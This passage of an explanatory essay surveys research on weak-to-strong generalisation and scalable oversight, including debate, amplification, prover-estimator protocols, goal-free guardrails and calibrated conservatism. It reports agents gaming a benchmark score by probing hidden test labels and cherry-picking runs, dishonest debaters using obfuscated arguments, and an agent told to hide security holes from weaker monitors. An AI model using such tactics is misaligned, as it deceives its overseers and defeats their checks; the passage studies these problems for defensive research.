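Burns and colleagues found several ways to improve these numbers. On the language tasks, they added a term to the training objective that favours confident answers from the student even where they contradict the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. A GPT-4 model with a supervisor at roughly the level of GPT-2 ended up close to the level of GPT-3.5. Using a chain of models, each labelling examples for a slightly larger one, helped in chess, but only a little on language tasks and not at all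 with reward models. Reward models gained about 10 to 20 points of PGR from extra training on the text of the conversations, without preference labels.

### How a student can beat the supervisor it copies

Suppose a supervisor labels film reviews as favourable or unfavourable and gets 70% right, with its mistakes scattered at random. Among the reviews that call a film a masterpiece, about 70% are labelled "favourable". A student trained on these labels can't predict which ones are wrong, so its best guess for every such review is "favourable". With enough examples, it can approach 100% accuracy.

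Suppose the supervisor labels every short review correctly and every long one incorrectly, and 30% of the reviews are long. The student can fit these labels perfectly by learning to reverse the correct answer for long reviews. It then scores 70%, the same as its supervisor.

Burns and colleagues trained students on several sets of labels that had the same accuracy but different mistakes. The performance gap recovered (PGR) varied enormously between sets. Students often kept improving throughout training when the mistakes were random, but they soon learned to reproduce mistakes that fell on the longest texts.

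#### What pretraining contributes

Real supervisors make mistakes of both kinds, and much of the theoretical work from 2026 is about which ones a student drops. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) represent a concept as a direction in a high-dimensional space, and learning the concept as turning towards that direction. A student that starts in a random direction has almost no information about the correct one, because in 10,000 dimensions the two are typically within about half a degree of perpendicular. The paper adapts an earlier theorem to show that, for sufficiently hard concepts, such a student makes no progress even with correct labels.

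Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from unlabelled data, can provide a much better starting point. Let D be the student's distance from the correct direction. Yao and colleagues prove that once D is small enough, training on the supervisor's labels satisfies

pull towards the truth ≥ μD² − φD

where μ measures how strongly correct labels would attract the student, and φ is a limit on how hard the supervisor's systematic bias can push it off course. The right-hand side is positive as long as D is greater than φ/μ. With μ = 1 and φ = 0.1, the student keeps getting closer to the truth until it is about 0.1 away. From there the bias can cancel the pull, and more labels from the same supervisor won't help. To get closer, the student needs a less biased supervisor.

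The proof guarantees this only for students that start within a few degrees of the truth, or less than one degree in some cases, though in simulations it worked from as far away as about 50 degrees. Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of versions of models from the Pythia and OLMo language model families, saved at different points in pretraining. The early versions did not outperform their supervisors, but later ones did, and the change was fairly abrupt. A built-in steering module that rewards a learner from its first day lacks the advantage of a pretrained learner, at least early on.

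In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) study a student that already has a rough version of the concept. In their model, the true reward is a sum of parts, one for each task. The student has narrowed each task down to a small region of s dimensions but doesn't know the exact direction. A weak model that specialises in one task then supplies the labels. The number of labels the student needs grows as s^(3/2), regardless of the input's total number of dimensions. With s = 100 and 10,000 input dimensions, the student needs about 1,000 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms, while a learner without the prior knowledge would need at least about 10,000.

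Under some conditions, the student also keeps what it knew about other tasks, whereas ordinary fine-tuning can erase knowledge of related ones. However, the proof shows only that the student's error on the target task falls to about the level of its supervisor's. It explains well how a few rough labels can bring out a concept, but explains less fully how the student outperforms its supervisor.

#### How a bottleneck filters out errors

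A student can outperform its supervisor even without any advantage in size or training. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a supervisor and a student that are the same kind of linear model and learn by the same rule. The supervisor learns from noisy data, and the student learns from a limited number of examples that the supervisor has labelled. These examples are too few for the student to reproduce its supervisor exactly. If what it fails to reproduce is mostly noise, it outperforms the supervisor.

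In an idealised case, the data contain 2 major patterns, each with a true effect of 10, and 100 minor ones, each with a true effect of 0.1. The supervisor's estimate of every effect is off by 1.

| What the student picks up | Total squared error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 × 10² + 100 × 0.1² = 201 |
| The major patterns only | 2 × 1² + 100 × 0.1² = 3 |
| Everything the supervisor learned | 102 × 1² = 102 |

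A student trained on a moderate number of examples tends to learn the signal without the noise, because the major patterns show up even in a small sample. With too few examples it misses the signal, and with too many it copies the noise. If the student also has more features than its supervisor, either the number of examples or the number of features can limit what it learns. The scarcer of the two determines what gets filtered out, and adding more of the other only makes the student's estimates steadier.

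There is some evidence that further training on weak supervision can erode a stronger language model's gains. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large 2025 study of models trained on other models' outputs, in which adding examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage. Burns and colleagues saw something similar in reward modelling. When the capability gap was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best point would have added about 5 points of performance gap recovered (PGR), but they could identify that point only by checking against correct labels.

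In favourable cases, the theoretical gains are large. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, find settings in which the student's error scales as the square of the supervisor's, so reducing the supervisor's error tenfold reduces the student's a hundredfold. They also find settings with no improvement. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, show that a student can learn at the best possible rate even when its supervisor's error doesn't shrink with more data. Both papers study simple models with idealised data.

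*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) distinguishes a supervisor's noise, which the student can average away, from its blind spots, which are patterns the supervisor can't represent. Filtering can't restore these patterns. The supervisor's labels train the student to ignore them, including ones it could have learned from correct labels, and this immediately caps the student's performance.

#### Telling which errors a student will inherit

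The supervisor's accuracy alone doesn't reveal whether a student will improve on it. In one of the simpler cases that Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out,

student's error = error it would have with correct labels + the part of the supervisor's error it can represent

In two situations, the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These numbers could arise if the supervisor's error consists of a part of size 4 and a part of size 1, and the student would have an error of 2 even with correct labels. The student's total error is 2 + 1 = 3 if it can represent only the small part, and 2 + 4 = 6 if it can represent only the large part, which is worse than the supervisor's error of 5.

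Li and Cai prove that no amount of unlabelled data can always distinguish such situations. Some correct labels are necessary, though often not many. These are easy to get for film reviews, but people may have no reliable way to get even a few for a plan that no human understands.

A student is better placed to correct its supervisor if the two make different mistakes. To measure this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing formula:

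similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement here means both models are right or both are wrong. Two unrelated models, each with 90% accuracy, would agree 82% of the time by chance, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they actually agree 91% of the time, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refine the formula to account for how confident each model is and which wrong answer it gives. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets, students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors.

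They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. So if developers use last year's best model to supervise this year's, the supervisor may be more accurate than the small models in these experiments, but the student may be worse at noticing the supervisor's errors.

### Reward models when preferences shift

Most experiments test the student on the same sort of data it trained on, but a steering module has to work in situations its designers didn't collect data for. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, therefore trained reward models on one set of human preferences and tested them on others. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, which differ in prompts, style and annotation rules. The supervisors were language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and the students had 8 billion.

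One student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data beat its supervisor by 1.48 percentage points on that data, but by only 0.52 on another harmlessness dataset, RAIL. Another, trained on a dataset called PKU-SafeRLHF with the method that favours confident answers, had a PGR of 1,537.5% on its own data but a net score of −0.39 points on Anthropic's. The net score is the student's gain over its supervisor on the new data, minus any loss on the original data. A PGR this large arises when the strong ceiling and the supervisor score almost the same, so that the formula divides by nearly zero, which is why it is worth checking the raw accuracies as well.

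A third method, SEAM, has the strong model write reasons and the weak model choose the label. One student trained this way on the dataset HelpSteer3 beat its supervisor by 9.95 points on Anthropic's helpfulness data, but scored 15.67 points below the supervisor on HelpSteer3 itself.

Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels distorts useful concepts from pretraining to fit the peculiarities of one dataset. Their remedy, ANCHOR, adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

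total loss = mismatch with the supervisor's labels + λ × drift from the pretrained model's internal representations

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In one case, this raised the student's gain on unfamiliar data from 0.60 to 4.41 points. ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. Even so, one student trained with it on HelpSteer3 did slightly better than its supervisor there and 2.61 points worse on Anthropic's helpfulness data. People would probably describe both datasets as being about helpful answers, so this is a fairly mild shift compared with what a powerful agent might meet.

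Other work also finds that the outcome depends on details a designer may not know. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses labels that depend on an accidental cue, as when a classifier recognises cows by the grass around them. Whether the student improves depends on how similar it is to its supervisor and on how common each group of examples is in the data. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), wrong labels given with high confidence can prevent the student from learning at all when the data shift. It proposes using the supervisor's internal representations to learn when to trust the supervisor's labels.

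A supervisor may also be reliable only on easy cases. Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles with correct answers, and the models got better at chess puzzles on average, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before, and sometimes slightly worse.

### Setting AI agents to work on the problem

Weak-to-strong generalisation has a clear score, performance gap recovered (PGR), which makes it a convenient problem to hand over to AI. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 tried to raise the PGR on a dataset of chat preferences. The supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a best PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days.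 Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* puts the cost at about $18,000, or $22 for each hour an agent worked.

Several of the agents' methods resemble the theory. One compares the weak labels with how the student's pretrained network groups the examples, and keeps only the half of the examples whose labels fit best. This removes many of the labels that conflict with what the student learned in pretraining. The method reached a PGR of 0.75.

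The methods didn't always transfer. The best one also worked on maths and coding problems, while a second worked on maths but failed on code. Wen and colleagues also adapted one of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's training system. The improvement was half a point, which could easily be chance. They suspect this was because they drew out the larger model's preferences poorly, not because the method can't work at that scale.

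The agents also gamed the score. On the maths problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often right, which made both the supervisor and the student unnecessary. They worked out hidden test labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. They also trained many versions from different random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. The researchers predicted none of these tricks. Because the agents could submit without limit, they were in effect tuning their methods on the test itself, so the score of 0.97 probably overstates how well those methods would do on fresh data. The more convincing evidence is that the best method carried over to two other kinds of problem.

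Other researchers have made progress by changing what the student copies. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, compare two weak models and train the student on the difference between them. For each possible next word, the training target is

student's original score + α × (better weak model's score − worse weak model's score)

where α sets how strongly the difference counts. If the student's original model gives a word a score of 3, the better weak model gives it 2 and the worse one 1, then with α = 1 the target is 4. Subtracting removes much of what the weak models have in common, including their shared limitations. With weak models of 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, an 8-billion-parameter student improved from 17.0% to 23.0% on competition mathematics, although the better weak model scored only 14.9%. The gain in coding was much smaller, from 57.6%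 to 58.8%.

Automated research has also moved on to more direct alignment problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents work on ten measurable failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced these failures significantly.

### From better judgements to better motives

People's mistakes may be much easier to imitate than those of a small language model. Future models will have read enormous amounts of human writing, so they should be good at predicting what a human rater would say, including when the rater is wrong. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case of easy imitation by including the supervisor's answer in each question, so the model could simply copy it. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the method that favours confident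 answers.

More encouragingly, in the ordinary experiments the larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than the smaller ones. But those students hadn't been pretrained to predict the output of weak models, whereas language models are pretrained to predict what people write. The students had probably also seen human-level answers to similar questions during pretraining, which would make good answers easier to bring out. The image experiment avoids this second problem, because its students had never seen a category label before.

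The bank-balance script is a harder case than any of these supervisors because it makes the same mistake about loans every time. A learner that understands loans can predict this error perfectly, and the theory gives no reason to expect the learner to filter it out. The argument for weak supervision is much stronger for a human rater who sometimes misses a loan than for a script that can't tell loans from sales.

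Even a student with a PGR of 1 would only have shown that it can make the right judgements. Byrnes's sociopaths could pass a quiz about honourable behaviour without wanting to behave honourably, and nearly all the experiments here have the same limitation. Burns and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They hope to elicit what a model knows about whether an action is safe or a statement is true, then use that knowledge as a reward model for training another system or consult it directly.

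A reward model trained this way could still be a big improvement on a simple steering module. Its judgements would come from a system with a world model as rich as the learner's, so the reward could depend on whether an action is safe, which no simple script can detect. But the reward model would also have to stay accurate when the learner searches for its errors, which these experiments mostly don't test.

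The plan also assumes that a pretrained model has no long-term goals, and so no reason to give misleading answers. This is more plausible for a model that has only learned to predict text than for the learners Byrnes expects, which need some drives from the start. Such a learner may already have goals by the time it has the knowledge.

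## The view that the supervisor must be strengthened

A learner may drop its supervisor's random mistakes, but nothing leads it to drop mistakes the supervisor makes consistently. Some researchers therefore prefer to prevent the mistakes. They accept that the supervisor is weaker than the learner and look for ways to make the supervisor's judgements reliable enough to learn from.

Suppose an AI has written a 300-page report concluding that an old railway bridge can safely carry heavier trains. A transport official has one afternoon to decide whether the report deserves a reward. She is sensible and can follow a short argument, but she isn't an engineer. If she rewards reports for looking thorough, training will teach the AI to produce that appearance.

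The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that inaccurate judgements also leave developers unable to tell how their AI currently behaves. Scalable oversight methods aim to let a weaker supervisor judge a stronger system reliably, and he calls their viability a key open question. He also thinks it is unclear which flaws in a training signal lead to which dangers. For example, an AI that learned to cheat on its reports wouldn't necessarily try to take over the world.

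### Breaking the judgement into smaller ones

Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification in 2018. They assume that the official can split a hard question into easier ones even when she can't answer it herself. The summary that Irving, Christiano and Amodei give in *AI safety via debate* (2018) comes down to a repeated cycle:

1. The official splits "Is the bridge safe for heavier trains?" into smaller questions, such as whether the steel measurements are right and whether the calculations use the new trains' weight.
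2. Copies of the current AI answer the smaller questions, splitting them again where necessary.
3. The official combines the answers into an overall answer.
4. Developers train the AI to give that overall answer directly.
5. The improved AI helps with harder questions, and the cycle starts again.

Her time is scarce, so developers also train one model to imitate how she splits questions and another to imitate how she combines answers.

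Amplification replaces a judgement the supervisor can't make with many that she can, but it depends on her splitting questions sensibly and on the smallest answers being right. If she asks ten questions, and the AI splits each into ten and then each of those into ten more, there are 1,000 small questions. Suppose the AI gets each one right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, and the conclusion depends on all of them. The chance that all 1,000 are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so she still needs a way to stop small errors from adding up.

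Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in the same year, splits up evaluation. Developers first train assistants for narrow jobs that the official can judge herself, such as checking a table against the original measurements or finding the pages a conclusion relies on. Her ratings train a reward model for each job, and the reward model trains the assistant. With the assistants' help, she then rates whole bridge reports, and those ratings train a reward model for the AI that writes them. Once that AI is reliable, it can help her judge something harder, such as a plan for the national rail network.

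Here she has to trust the first assistants. If errors in tables are rare and she usually misses them, an assistant can earn good ratings by always reporting that the table is correct. She will then rely on that false assurance when she rates bridge reports, and her ratings will pass the mistake on to every later system.

### Feedback from written principles

In 2022, Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, which uses written principles to replace much of the work of human raters. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a principle, and rewrites it. Developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. Developers use those choices to train a reward model, which they then use to train the original model.

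A principle for bridge reports might be "prefer the report that is open about its uncertainties". An AI can compare thousands of long reports using such principles, while people only have to write them and check the results.

A language model partly answers Byrnes's worry about a team that writes its ethics up in a 700-page book but can't turn the book into code, because the model can read the book and output a score. But the team must trust the model's interpretation of the book and its knowledge of the subject it is scoring. A model that can't spot a wrong load calculation won't penalise one, even if the principle about accuracy is perfectly worded.

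### Debate

Irving and colleagues proposed giving the supervisor a second AI that benefits from exposing the first one's mistakes. In the simplest version, the two AIs each answer the same question, then take turns making a limited number of short statements. The supervisor judges which one gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards each AI for winning.

Suppose Alice says the bridge is safe, and Bob says it isn't, because page 212 uses the weight of the old trains. Alice replies that page 213 corrects for this. Bob replies that the correction covers the wagons but not the engines. The official can open page 213 and see who is right without understanding the rest of the report.

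The debate is short because it follows a single line of argument. Alice should choose her strongest defence and Bob his strongest objection, so the result is evidence about all the arguments they left out. A debater who abandons an argument halfway loses. Both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The plan assumes that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

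#### Why a weak judge can decide hard problems

Irving and colleagues make this more precise using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

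| What H sees | When the answer is yes | Problems H can decide |
|---|---|---|
| The question q | H(q) accepts | P, those H can solve alone |
| An answer x as well | Some x makes H(q, x) accept | NP, those with answers H can check |
| An answer x and a rebuttal y | Some x makes H(q, x, y) accept for every y | Σ₂P, a larger class |
| A debate of polynomial length | Alice has a winning reply to everything Bob might say | PSPACE |

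PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof uses a standard theorem that any such problem can be written as "there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is a next move…", ending in a check that runs in polynomial time. A debate has the same form, so the debater with the right answer always has a winning strategy.

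Suppose the bridge report relies on a simulation of about a million steps, and the official can check only one. Alice states how long a crack will be at the end and at the halfway point. If her final figure is false, at least one half of the simulation contains an error, and Bob says which. Alice then gives the figure for the middle of that half, and they repeat the process, halving the disputed part each round. Since 2²⁰ is about a million, after 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the official checks.

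This only works if the simulation contains no randomness. If it includes random gusts of wind, Alice can choose gusts that are each plausible but together almost impossible.

The judge may not have to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that any problem a debate can decide can be decided by a debate in which the judge makes only about log n queries to the transcript, where n is the length of the input. For an input of a million symbols, that is a small multiple of 20 queries.

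Irving and colleagues also tried debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels. With randomly chosen pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate, an honest player argued for the right digit and a liar for a wrong one, and each revealed three pixels. When the liar had to commit to a digit at the start, the honest player won for 88.9% of the images, where a win meant beating all nine possible lies. The win rate fell to 74.4% when the liar could change its answer during the debate.

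People are less dependable than an algorithm. The official may hold a false belief that both debaters know she won't give up, or miss a flaw in an inference about concepts she doesn't understand. Training could also go in circles, because once both debaters become honest they may forget how to expose lies, and one of them could then start winning by lying again. The official has to trust her own judgement of the last small claim, and that Bob really opposes Alice and is about as capable as she is.

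### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano describe in *Debate update* a problem that appeared when people debated physics questions. They had already found remedies for several simpler tricks, such as a dishonest debater making a vague claim and deciding later what it meant. To counter that trick, their rules for AI debates let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute.

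Researchers studying debate found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can defend a wrong answer by asserting a series of related claims, each of which would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true otherwise. If it makes ten such claims, the chance that all of them are true is only about 1 in 1,000. The debater has therefore almost certainly made a false claim in support of its answer, but neither it nor its opponent knows which one.

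Suppose Alice's safety case has 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. Bob knows from a separate test that the bridge is unsafe, but he can't find the error. If the official checks 20 steps at random, she has a 2% chance of finding it. Otherwise, all 20 steps pass, as they would in an honest safety case of the same length, so she can hardly tell the two apart.

Prime numbers provide a cleaner example. A fast test can show that a huge number has factors without finding them. Alice can claim that the number is prime because it has no factors below some point and none above it. Bob knows that one of these statements is false, but he can't say which without solving a problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

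The PSPACE theorem avoids this difficulty by giving the debaters unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that with realistic debaters, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have the resources to verify. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the set of problems that debate can settle shrinks from PSPACE to a class called MA, in which one party supplies a proof and a judge who can use randomness checks it. Barnes and Christiano think the same problem may limit amplification, where someone also has to find the bad answer among many good ones.

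They also point out that debate checks step-by-step reasoning, while much knowledge comes from experience. An engineer who has inspected hundreds of bridges may be right to distrust one but unable to write an argument the official can follow. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that AI's advantage over people probably comes less from computation than from facts it has learned about the world. If so, a theory that treats the AI as a very fast calculator leaves out much of what the supervisor needs to check.

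#### Asking for probabilities

One response, from 2024, makes debaters write out the full argument in advance, with an answer to every possible objection. This protects the honest debater but would make the bridge report enormously long. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes another response, in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw.

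Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only gives the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too low or too high, and the debate continues with that subclaim. In the last round, the judge determines the truth. If Alice said "too low", she receives

reward = truth − Bob's probability

where truth is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. If she said "too high", the sign reverses. Earlier rounds work similarly but compare Bob's estimate with what his next set of estimates implies.

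Suppose the report has ten chapters, one of which contains a fatal error that neither debater can locate. Bob says that the conclusion is almost certainly false and that each chapter has a 90% chance of being right. This is consistent, because one bad chapter is enough to make the conclusion false. If Alice picks a chapter and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 if the chapter is right and loses 0.9 if it is wrong. On average she gets

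0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

so she gains nothing from the obfuscation. Under the older rules, Bob would have had to pick a chapter to attack and would have lost nine times out of ten.

Bob could use the same tactic against an honest report, so the protocol accepts only arguments that can survive small doubts. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. If the conclusion needs all ten chapters, ρ is 10. If it needs only a majority of published studies, and two-thirds support it, ρ is 4 however many studies there are. In a debate with d levels of splitting, an honest Alice with a stable argument can expect a payoff of at least

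1/ρᵈ⁺¹

With three levels, this is 1/256 for ρ = 4 and 1/10,000 for ρ = 10. If she knows the right answer but has only a fragile argument for it, she may lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish fragile true arguments from fragile false ones.

The theorem shows that for any dishonest Alice, some Bob exists who wins on average and doesn't need much more computation than she does. Constructing him as the proof does requires the true answers, so developers would have to find him by training. The bound on his size also grows as 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and over a billion for ten. Three of the collaborators found and fixed an error in the original main theorem's definition of stability, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

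In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) introduced a simpler protocol in which Bob chooses between two moves. He can show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or he can pick one of her subclaims at random to debate further. If she says that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion that needs a majority, and the conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 subclaims must be false. A random pick therefore has about a one in four chance of finding a false one. If she says that only 50 papers support it, a single bad paper could overturn the conclusion, so Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive.

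With three levels of such claims, one debate has at least about a 1/4³, or 1 in 64, chance of catching a lie. About 190 debates would catch it 95% of the time, whereas the full tree has 99³, or nearly a million, claims at the bottom. Unlike the 2025 protocol, this one gives a guarantee for each individual question, and Bob's honest strategy works whatever Alice does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better for such arguments if its only information about human judgement comes from the judge's answers to questions.

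These results largely answer the objection for arguments that rest on many independent pieces of evidence. A mathematical proof is different because one wrong step invalidates it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using proof-checking software for mathematical subclaims and debating the rest. In the bridge example, software could check the load calculations while the debaters argued about whether the rust measurements were representative.

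The debate still depends on the official's answers to the smallest questions. If she consistently underestimates rust, an honest debater who estimates it correctly will lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave such systematic errors to future work, along with the risk that debaters hide information in their subclaims.

#### Less adversarial alternatives

When two models debate, a persuasive liar can beat an honest debater who explains things badly. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a process based on mediation instead. The models look for the source of their disagreement, concede what is right in each other's arguments, and narrow the dispute until they settle it. This should reward rhetoric less, but the supervisor then has to trust that the models haven't agreed on a wrong answer.

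When a user has only one model's answer, as is often the case, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases acceptance on a series of checks the user runs. The guarantee depends on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the user performs a check incorrectly. If those rates are at most 10% and 5%, and the rounds are independent, a false claim survives three rounds at most 0.15³, or about 0.3%, of the time. But whoever uses the method has to supply both rates, and measuring them for bridge reports would require some reports whose correctness is already known.

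### Capable models as steering modules

Developers can also keep a built-in steering module but make it much more capable. After the bank-balance agent finishes a deal, they could give the record to a language model, ask whether the deal earned an honest profit, and turn the answer into a reward. The language model can distinguish a loan from a sale, so this removes the most obvious weakness of the original script. It could also read all 300 pages of the bridge report.

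The agent would then search for deals that look honest to the language model. The seriousness of this problem depends on how designers use the model. People rarely fool their own spider detectors because they seldom have anything to gain from it. Similarly, the learner would have less incentive to fool a language model that only helped train it to recognise, say, deception than one whose score it tried to raise at every step. Either way, the developers must trust the language model's judgement and motives, so they still have an alignment problem, though perhaps an easier one if the model only has to evaluate.

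#### A guardrail without goals

Yoshua Bengio wants the supervising system to have no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues describe a "Scientist AI" that forms theories to explain what it observes and answers questions with probabilities. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action causes harm and block the action if that chance is too high.

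It would consider many theories, not only the most likely one:

P(harm) = sum over theories of P(theory given the data) × P(harm if the theory is true)

Suppose the action is to send a heavier train over the bridge. One theory, with a 95% probability, is that the steel is sound, which gives a 0.1% chance of collapse. Another, with a 5% probability, is that the steel has hidden cracks, which gives a 40% chance. The weighted total is 0.00095 + 0.02, or about 2.1%. A guardrail with a 1% limit therefore blocks the action, even though the risk under the most likely theory alone is below the limit.

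Hawkins's goal-free cortex couldn't do anything useful until someone added goals, but here an agent acts and the Scientist AI only answers questions. Developers would have to trust that its training leaves it without goals, that its theories include one close to the truth, and that its concept of harm matches their own. If its theories didn't include hidden cracks, it would confidently approve the train, much as Russell's assistant books the wrong trip. A guardrail also leaves the agent's motives unchanged, so a badly motivated agent will keep looking for plans whose harm the guardrail underestimates.

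#### Reading the learner's internal states

A reward model normally sees only the finished text. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, also give it the learner's hidden states, the lists of numbers inside the network from which it produces its words. They found that answers with the same human preference label tend to have more similar hidden states. Their system, R2M, mixes two sources:

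combined = ω × the reward model's own reading + (1 − ω) × information from the learner's hidden states

The weight ω starts near 1 and falls during training, so the hidden states count for more as the learner moves away from the behaviour that the reward model originally learned to judge. In chat tests, the learner's win rate was 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points higher than with ordinary training.

R2M updates the reward model without new human ratings. After each round, it takes the answers the reward model scored highest and lowest, treats the first as better, and trains the model on the pair. It also trains the model to spread its scores further apart. If the reward model already scores long bridge reports above accurate ones, both steps could strengthen that tendency. The learner's internal states help the reward model keep up as the learner changes, but the reward model's original scoring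 still determines which answers count as better.

Byrnes wants rewards to depend on what the AI is thinking, and R2M shows that this is technically feasible. However, R2M is designed to produce better-rated answers, and Huang and colleagues don't test whether it can detect dishonest intentions.

### Rules for when the learner should defer

Even a good supervisor can't check everything. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study when an AI should ask for help and when a person should step in. At each step in their model, the AI chooses whether to act on its own or ask, and at the same time the person chooses whether to trust or oversee. The person can replace the AI's action only if the AI asks and the person oversees.

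One theorem guarantees, under two assumptions, that if the AI gains by acting on its own instead of asking, the person doesn't lose by it. First, there must be a single quantity, the same for both players, that changes by exactly as much as a player's own expected reward when that player changes strategy. Second, the person must not benefit just from being asked more often. Both assumptions hold if the AI and the person share one reward, but then the theorem is obvious, because anything that helps one helps the other. If each player's reward can differ from a shared one by up to κ per step, the person's loss can reach 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.99 that is 400κ, so even a small difference in rewards makes the guarantee very weak.

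In their first experiment, a simulated robot must avoid lava that was absent during its original training. Apart from a small cost per step, the shared reward is

−50 for an unsafe action, −0.1 if the AI asks, −0.1 if the person oversees

If we consider one step alone, asking and overseeing together carry a penalty of 0.2, so they are worthwhile if the chance of an unsafe action is above 0.2/50, or 0.4%. The two players learned to avoid the lava completely while intervening on about 28% of steps. A second experiment used tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock, with a language model playing the person. The AI asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones.

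These rewards also allow a bad stable outcome. If the person never oversees, asking lowers the AI's reward by 0.1 and changes nothing else. If the AI never asks, overseeing achieves nothing either. Neither player can improve the outcome alone, even when there is lava ahead. Training avoided this outcome in the experiments, but the theorems don't rule it out.

For the bridge report, the rules could require the AI to stop and ask before relying on a doubtful measurement. But someone would first have to specify which actions are unsafe in each situation, and the AI would have to defer voluntarily. Overman and Bayati deliberately leave out any way to override an AI that doesn't ask.

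#### Calibrated conservatism

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, do allow weaker overseers to overrule an agent. The agent proposes several actions and rates how useful each would be. One of them must be a harmless baseline, such as keeping the current weight limit on the bridge. Several overseers score every action, and the system picks the one with the highest value of

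usefulness − λ × total difference between the overseers' scores for this action and for the baseline

Suppose raising the weight limit has a usefulness of 0.9 and a total difference of 2, while the baseline has a usefulness of 0.3. Raising the limit scores 0.7 when λ = 0.1, which is higher than the baseline's score, but only 0.1 when λ = 0.4, which is lower.

After each decision, the system observes the harm, from 0 to 1, and adjusts its caution:

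λ ← λ + η(harm − target)

With η = 0.3 and a target of 5%, a fully harmful decision raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless decisions to undo the increase from one harmful decision, so the long-run rate of harmful decisions settles at no more than one in 20. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, as long as the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from the baseline.

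Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each, and half the time the researchers told it to hide a security hole in the most thorough one. The quickest solution served as the baseline. Ten overseers running on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 each saw the proposed code and four random files.

| Rule | Chosen solutions with a planted hole | Problems solved |
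|---|---|---|
| Always choose the quickest | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
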